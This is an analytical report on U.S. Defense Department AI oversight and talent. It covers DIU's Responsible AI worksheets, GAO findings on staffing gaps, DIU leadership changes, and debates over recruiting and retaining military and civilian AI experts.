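The department restored 15 of the 59 posts within about seven months. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, though staffing was only one reason. The officers who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had taken on more programs, or programs in fields they didn't know, and that the military was now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented flaws. The law protected the office's existence and its reporting to Congress, but set no minimum number of staff.

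### The Defense Innovation Unit as a workplace

DIU's staff make smaller decisions but more of them. A program manager helps a military customer define a problem, chooses companies to build prototypes and negotiates what they must deliver. A successful prototype can lead to a production contract without a new competition, so an early choice by a fairly junior official can determine what the military uses for years.

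The unit began building the department's ethical principles into this work in March 2020 and published its Responsible AI Guidelines in November 2021. The guidelines are worksheets for the planning, development and deployment of a system. Vendors, military customers and program managers answer questions about who might be harmed, how they will measure performance and what they will do about errors. Participants in the training workshop practice on an imaginary fleet of pizza delivery drones. Jared Dunnmon, then DIU's technical director for AI, told Federal News Network that the unit wrote the guidelines for its own programs and hoped others would adopt them.

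Eleven vendors tried the guidelines in 2022, and the Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* describes their experience. A worksheet took very roughly two to six hours at each stage. Some vendors gave answers too short to assess, and one hesitated to explain how it checked for bias for fear of revealing trade secrets. The unit resolved that case by promising confidentiality and asking for a description of the measures instead of source code.

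A contract could require a vendor to complete the worksheets to DIU's satisfaction, which gave the program manager some power. But completing them meant only that the vendor had identified and documented the problems. A system with a serious known flaw could still get through the process, and someone else would decide whether to field it.

The review also found that military customers rarely budgeted for monitoring a model after deployment and often relied on vendors to monitor themselves. As far as DIU knew, nobody in the defense world had audited a deployed AI system. Three years later, three of GAO's ten respondents still couldn't say whether anyone would monitor their system continuously.

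After the pilot, the AI office built the guidelines into its Responsible AI Toolkit, a web application that guides a project team through its risks and suggests tools for dealing with them. Johnson and Hanna planned a version to support the senior reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires for autonomous weapons, as well as versions for classified networks. But a Marine Corps respondent to GAO's survey said that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. It is unclear how many of DIU's own vendors still use the worksheets.

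DIU has since changed direction. Its director, Doug Beck, resigned in August 2025 (Albon, 2025, *Defense Innovation Unit head Doug Beck resigns*). Owen West, a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader, took over in early 2026. At the time, the unit had seven technology priorities, including AI (Bennet, 2026, *New DIU Director Owen West Leading Agency's Tech Priority Realignment*). By July, West had cut them to three: drones, autonomous warfare and "kill webs" (networks that connect sensors to weapons).

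West left day-to-day charge of DIU in October 2026 to run Project Agincourt, which is planning a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Travis Metz, who had led the Pentagon's billion-dollar drone-buying program, became acting director. Metz reports directly to Hegseth, according to a Pentagon source cited in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’* (Vincent, 2026). The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem* places DIU's operations under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, so in practice its staff may answer to both officials.

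Hegseth wants the new command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. A November 30 memo set October 1, 2027 as the date for a first working version (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. Hegseth chose the project's second-in-command, Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief petty officer (an enlisted rank), outside the normal promotion process.

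### Where people go next

Gregory Allen's career shows what a civilian post in the AI office can lead to. He came to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center from the space company Blue Origin, worked as the center's director of strategy and policy, and moved in 2022 to CSIS, a Washington think tank. That June he wrote that confusion about Directive 3000.09 was widespread, and the department revised the directive about seven months later. In October he published a widely read analysis of the new US controls on selling advanced chips to China. The controls had little to do with his old job, so the credibility he gained there evidently carried over to a related subject.

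It is hard to say how much of that credibility came from Allen's time at the Pentagon. He had co-written a well-known Harvard report on AI and national security in 2017, before he joined the center. He also served while the center was new and still working out its strategy. Someone leaving in 2026, after a year of revising old guidance to match Hegseth's memo, might gain less credibility from the job.

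Other people stay in the department and make lateral moves. Bonnie Evangelista helped found the Tradewinds Marketplace, where the department shops for commercial AI and data products. In October 2026 she took charge of buying for the Pentagon's new drone team (Vincent, 2026, *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team*). Knowing how to buy software quickly seems to have been useful under administrations with very different views of AI ethics.

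### Do safety staff lend a good name to other people's decisions?

A department that wants to field a targeting system quickly has to answer doubts from Congress, allies, the public and its suppliers' engineers. It can point to its ethical principles, its Responsible AI staff and its council. This answer is more convincing when the staff are sincere and capable. If the staff can't delay or change anything, they might do more good by staying away.

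The slides by Johnson and Hanna list public and industry trust among the benefits of Responsible AI. Counting trust as a benefit is fine when the checks are real. But for most of a year the department had a coordinating council that never met, and an outsider reading its policy documents would not have known.

One reply is that rules written inside the department become standards that auditors can apply. GAO's report is good evidence for this. The department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI contained 64 tasks, and GAO could report that 29 of them were unfinished in April 2026 only because the plan had listed them. The department could hardly dispute a standard it had written itself, and it accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing shortage. However, it accepted them by email, and GAO's account includes no completion date. Earlier GAO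 recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce were still open in May 2026. The written rules were useful for exposing the failure, but so far they have done little to fix it.

Another reply is that leaving a post empty protects nobody. People did notice when the council's work stopped, since officials in four components told GAO that they had run into problems during the gap that collaboration would have helped with. And the seven vacancies did not make the January strategy any more cautious. But a vacancy can be a warning. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) opens its summary with the shortage. If the division had filled all ten posts with people who had no authority, the press coverage would have been less critical and the decisions might have been the same.

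The evidence supports the worry for the leadership of the Responsible AI Division as it stood in 2026. Whoever runs the division speaks for the program in public, while the under secretary above them controls the board that can waive the program's rules. A junior analyst in the same division lends the department very little prestige and could still do something useful, such as getting the toolkit onto classified networks. The Policy Branch is harder to judge. Its staff write rules that auditors may one day apply, but for now those rules have to follow Hegseth's memo, so the job suits someone who broadly accepts the memo and wants to get the details right.

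The replies are much stronger for the test office. Its staff test whether weapons work, and their director can tell Congress what they find. When one of them leaves, that person's programs go to a colleague who may not know the field, so a safety-minded engineer who took one of those jobs would fill a gap that GAO has documented. DIU's program managers also have a good case for staying, because they can reject a poor worksheet or write the cost of monitoring into a contract before anyone signs it. Since July 2026, though, most of those contracts are likely to be for drones and the networks that direct them.

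## The War on the Rocks debate on AI talent and the value of uniformed service

War on the Rocks is an online magazine on defense and foreign policy that Ryan Evans started in 2013. It advertises analysis by "warriors, diplomats, and scholars" and says that policymakers and military leaders trust it. Since at least 2018, its contributors have argued about where the military should find people who understand software and AI.

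The slogan matters because the debate over AI talent is partly about who counts as an expert, and the site treats time inside the system as a strong qualification. Eleven people wrote seven of the main articles, and eight of them had served in uniform or still did. Those who have served know where the personnel system fails. But all eleven writers assume that the military should use more software and AI. By "talent" they nearly always mean people who build or run these systems, and they write little about the people who set the rules.

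### Too few recruits, or too few who stay

In *The Pentagon Still Cannot Manage Cyber Talent at Scale. Here's the Fix*, Phillips (2026) argues that the Pentagon's main trouble with cyber staff begins after they join. Phillips spent 20 years as a Navy psychologist, designing tests and training. He now works for IntelliGenesis and acknowledges a commercial interest in the answer.

Some cyber training runs close to two years, so the military loses a lot of money when a trainee fails late or leaves as soon as the service obligation ends. The military's general entrance exam is too broad to show who will be good at which cyber job. The department accepts certificates as proof of skill, but nobody has checked whether people who hold them perform better. It has divided cyber work into more than 70 roles and keeps their official qualification lists in Excel files. Phillips wants one data system that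 links each person's test scores, training, assignments and performance. He concedes that this is hard because the law requires each service to organize and train its own people.

Some evidence suggests that recruits are not the bottleneck. In July 2026, the Pentagon closed applications for its cyber apprenticeships early, after more than 15,000 people had applied (Graham 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). That shows plenty of interest at entry level, but not how many applicants could do the work.

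The best-known research on AI specifically is by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *The DOD’s Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce*, from 2021, describes informal networks and experiments within each service to find AI talent it already had. CSET's *To Get Better at AI, Get Better at Finding AI Talent* adds that no service had clearly defined its AI workforce or identified who was in it. This had not improved much by 2026, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can’t Attract & Keep It* found that the department still had no comprehensive data on which AI staff were leaving, or why.

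Captain Nathaniel Fairbank's January 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute gives the most detailed account of how the Army loses AI talent. The Army's AI Scholars program sends about 20 young officers a year to graduate school, mostly at Carnegie Mellon, and then to two years of work at the Army's AI center. The Army promoted four of the first seven scholars to come up for on-time promotion to major, compared with a normal rate of more than 80 percent for captains.

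Fairbank, a graduate of the program, blames timing. An officer has about four and a half years as a captain before the promotion board reviews their file. The program takes four years, a required military course takes six months, and a required leadership job takes at least a year, for a total of at least five and a half years. The scholars also compete with one another for top ratings, because a senior officer may give the top mark to no more than half of the people they rate.

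Seven officers is a tiny sample. If each had an 80 percent chance of promotion, four or fewer would still be promoted about 15 percent of the time, so the result could be bad luck. The calendar arithmetic is more convincing than the promotion rate. Fairbank also provides evidence for the other side. Carnegie Mellon turned down 12 of the Army's 20 nominees in his year because they were too weak academically, and in 2021 the most technical track filled only three of its ten places. So Phillips is probably right about the broad technical workforce, but people at the very top are scarce, and the Army seems to make that scarcity worse.

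### Soldiers, civilians, reservists or contractors

Perkins (2018), in *The Next New Military Specialty Should Be Software Developers*, made an early case for experts in uniform. As an Army engineer clearing roadside bombs, Perkins had relied on mechanics who could repair and adapt vehicles on the spot, but nobody could do the same for software. Contractors wrote it, the services may never have asked for the source code, and the military couldn't fix its own programs after a contract ended. Perkins pointed out that the services already train linguists for 18 to 24 months, and thought coding courses of three to six months could produce developers more cheaply.

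Perkins was too optimistic about teaching soldiers to code. In another 2018 article for War on the Rocks, Josh Lospinoso called the results of the services' training programs for hackers "depressing." He quoted General Paul Nakasone, then the head of Cyber Command, as saying that its best coders were 50 to 100 times better than their peers. If that is even roughly true, finding and keeping a few exceptional people matters more than putting thousands through a short course. AI models can also now write much of the routine code that Perkins wanted soldiers to learn, although someone still has to judge whether it works.

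James Ryseff, who was a software engineer for 13 years before joining the research organization RAND, thought the Pentagon should stop looking for people who would stay. In *How to (Actually) Recruit Talent for the AI Challenge*, Ryseff (2020) noted that typical employees at the big technology companies leave within three years, and that those companies accept it. New hires in national security often waited six months or more just for a clearance. Ryseff proposed moving software jobs to cities such as Seattle, welcoming people for short stints and using volunteers as open-source projects do. He argued that most military software is no more secret than a hospital's software.

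The Pentagon's War Force program, with its two-year terms, comes close to this idea. *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reports that it will recruit hundreds of engineers. Short stints suit engineering better than policy, though, because a developer can finish a useful tool in a few months, whereas Scharre's route to Directive 3000.09 took years.

A cheaper option is to train the people the Pentagon already has. In *Make Data Science Accessible for the Pentagon*, Loeb and Moore (2020) proposed a small group of experts for the hard problems and technicians with automated machine-learning tools for the rest. Their example was an Army reservist with a degree in hotel and restaurant management who led a data project for the department after about a year's training. Loeb, Moore and the reservist all worked for DataRobot, which sells such tools.

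In *The Department of Defense's Looming AI Winter* (2021), Losito, an Army warrant officer, and Anderson, an Army reservist, were more worried about where the experts worked. They feared that central offices such as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center separated troops from developers, so that the Pentagon would buy tools nobody wanted and then lose interest in AI. They wanted to shrink those offices, move their money and authority to fighting units, put developers in those units and teach AI in military schools. Their plan would probably produce more useful tools, but they say little about who outside the unit would check them, and the unfilled Responsible AI posts at the CDAO show how easily that work gets dropped.

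By 2026 some of this had happened without much planning. In *Every Soldier a Software Builder*, Army strategist Joyce (2026) describes soldiers making their own tools, including AI agents, on approved platforms such as Palantir's Army Vantage. These tools inherit the platform's security approval, so they need no separate review. Joyce thinks the Army now needs a way to sort good tools from bad ones more than it needs to hire engineers. He proposes registering every tool automatically, then formally reviewing those that have lasted 90 days, rank among the most used on their platform and have spread to at least two organizations.

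Popularity is a poor basis for deciding when to review a tool, because soldiers can like a tool that gives wrong answers. A planning tool with a subtle error could spread to several units before anyone had to examine it. A policy analyst who understood both software and soldiers would be well suited to writing a better rule.

The best example of combining civilian technical skill with military experience comes from *How Reservists Can Jumpstart Military Software Development* (McGee, Chew and Hutcheon, 2025), which describes a Marine Corps application that finds landing zones for evacuating the wounded. It took more than a minute to run until a marine with a doctorate in mathematics got it below ten seconds. The team also let users tap a map instead of typing coordinates, which required taking off their gloves. The mathematics came from civilian life, but noticing the problem with the gloves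 probably required experience on patrol.

The Marine Corps can't easily find such people. A reserve helicopter pilot who works in AI appears in its records only as a helicopter pilot. McGee and colleagues want the services to record civilian skills and let reservists work remotely, which they say cuts the cost of each training period by 40 to 70 percent. But a traditional reservist serves only about 300 hours a year, less than eight full-time weeks. That is enough time to improve an application but probably too little to run a department-wide policy.

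The Army has since created something like the specialty Perkins wanted. It set up an AI and machine-learning field for officers, called 49B, on October 31, 2025, and opened it to transfers starting in January 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Fairbank calls this a late step in the right direction but warns against putting all AI officers in one field. At the AI center, he saw infantry officers build the best infantry tools and logisticians build the best logistics tools. He prefers the logistics branch's approach of counting data jobs toward promotion.

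### The hiring freeze and the 2027 defense bill

For civilians, the department itself has been the main obstacle. Hegseth froze civilian hiring on February 28, 2025, and guidance from the Department of Defense (2025) then limited hiring to mission-essential employees while the freeze lasted. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) puts the year's hires at about 33,800, roughly 59,500 below the average for 2016 to 2024. The department's civilian workforce shrank by 9.9 percent during the year, to about 715,000.

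These figures cover everyone from accountants to surgeons, and managers could seek exemptions for national security posts, so AI offices may have done better. But MeriTalk reported that an official responsible for the cyber workforce expected the cuts and freeze to hurt that workforce. The freeze was still in force in January 2026, when officials told GAO they expected it to end once new hiring committees were in place. In March it was still preventing civilians posted overseas from taking new jobs in the US, according to Defense One's *A year into Hegseth’s cuts, defense civilians report ‘degraded performance’* (2026).

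In June 2026, President Trump also made it possible for managers to dismiss people at will from thousands of civil service jobs, including some at the Defense Department (Wagner, 2026, *Trump strips civil-service protections from thousands of feds*). Permanent policy jobs thus became less secure as well as harder to get while the Pentagon was advertising for short-term engineers.

Congress may change some of this through the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* picks out four provisions in House drafts from mid-2026:

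- Section 833 would require civilian buying staff to stay proficient in digital skills and AI.
- Section 834 would make people in critical buying jobs demonstrate that proficiency, and completed courses or certificates alone would not count as proof.
- Section 1106 would set up a trial that brings the government's Tech Force program into the department and hires for tested skills.
- Section 1108 would set up a trial of faster recruitment in critical technologies, with AI first on the list.

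Section 834 fits Phillips's complaint about certificates, but the department would write the test and could make it easy. The provisions on procurement staff probably matter most for policy, because those staff must judge vendors' claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that none of the four provisions deals with AI talent alone and that the last two are temporary. Congress had apparently not settled the bill by December 3, 2026, when the Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were still weighing chip export controls for it. It is unclear which of the four provisions will survive.

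### What service buys someone who wants policy work

A former Royal Navy officer concluded that command builds operational credibility more than policy credibility, and that the civil service is the faster way into policy. American experience mostly supports the claim about speed, since officers usually wait ten years for a policy role. An AI Scholar also owes the Army at least five years after graduating, so the free degree is poorly suited to someone who wants to be in a policy office soon. But the civil service is faster only when it is hiring, and the Pentagon did little hiring for much of 2025.

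Military service has still led to opportunities for several of the people in this debate. As a strategist, Joyce worked in OSD's policy organization, at Army headquarters and in the House of Representatives as an Army liaison. Perkins became a fellow at CNAS and ran the Defense Entrepreneurs Forum. McGee and colleagues describe how an informal club of marines who could code won a senior sponsor and became part of the Marine Innovation Unit, where a sergeant can lead a project if he is the best programmer. Fairbank built CamoGPT, a secure AI system that spread across the forces, well before the Pentagon launched its department-wide platform.

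People whose service didn't lead to policy work seldom write about it, so these cases are little help in estimating how often it does. They do show that service gives these writers credibility on the subjects of promotion boards, reserve duty and software that soldiers will actually use. Scharre relies on his military experience to argue about when a machine should be allowed to fire, but none of these writers does. The Royal Navy officer's distinction is fairly accurate, except that in the US the rules on personnel and purchasing are themselves an important part of AI policy.

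Service members can also use SkillBridge, which lets them work for a civilian employer during their last 180 days of service. More than 25,000 took part in fiscal 2025, according to The Cipher Brief's *America’s Veterans Are a Defense Tech Asset. We’re Wasting Them*. But commanders sometimes refuse or discourage it because they lose a person and get nothing in return, so it makes sense to ask early.

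### Executives in uniform

Members of Detachment 201 reverse the usual order by building a civilian career first and joining the Army afterward. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) describes them as part-time senior advisers who help the Army adopt technology quickly. 1A's *Why The U.S. Army Made Four Tech Executives Lieutenant Colonels* (2025) lists the first four as Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, an adviser to Thinking Machines Lab. Three more joined in June 2026, one from Cloudflare, one from the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures and one who had been a vice president at Reddit.

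Critics object that the executives have a financial stake in companies that sell to the military they advise. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) sets out the Army's reply. Members must stay out of any matter that affects their financial interests, file confidential financial disclosures and take ethics training every year. Lawyers review each task, and the law bars members from choosing vendors. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said that Sankar, for example, may not work on AI programs as a reservist but has helped the Army manage talent.

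This deals with the crudest conflict of interest, an executive awarding a contract to his own company. It does less about advice that shapes what the Army decides it needs. The Army credits the first group with influencing work on autonomous systems and investments in the defense industry, but gives few details. Even talent policy could affect sales, because a plan to have more soldiers build software could increase use of Palantir's Army Vantage. There is no public evidence that Sankar or anyone else gave self-interested advice, but the disclosures are confidential, so outsiders have to trust the Army's lawyers.

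DefenseScoop also asked why the executives couldn't advise as civilians. Miller said that they wanted to serve, and that units respond differently to someone in uniform who is willing to "wear the same face paint." He is probably right about the units, but Scharre and Fairbank earned that response over years of service, while the executives became lieutenant colonels on their first day.
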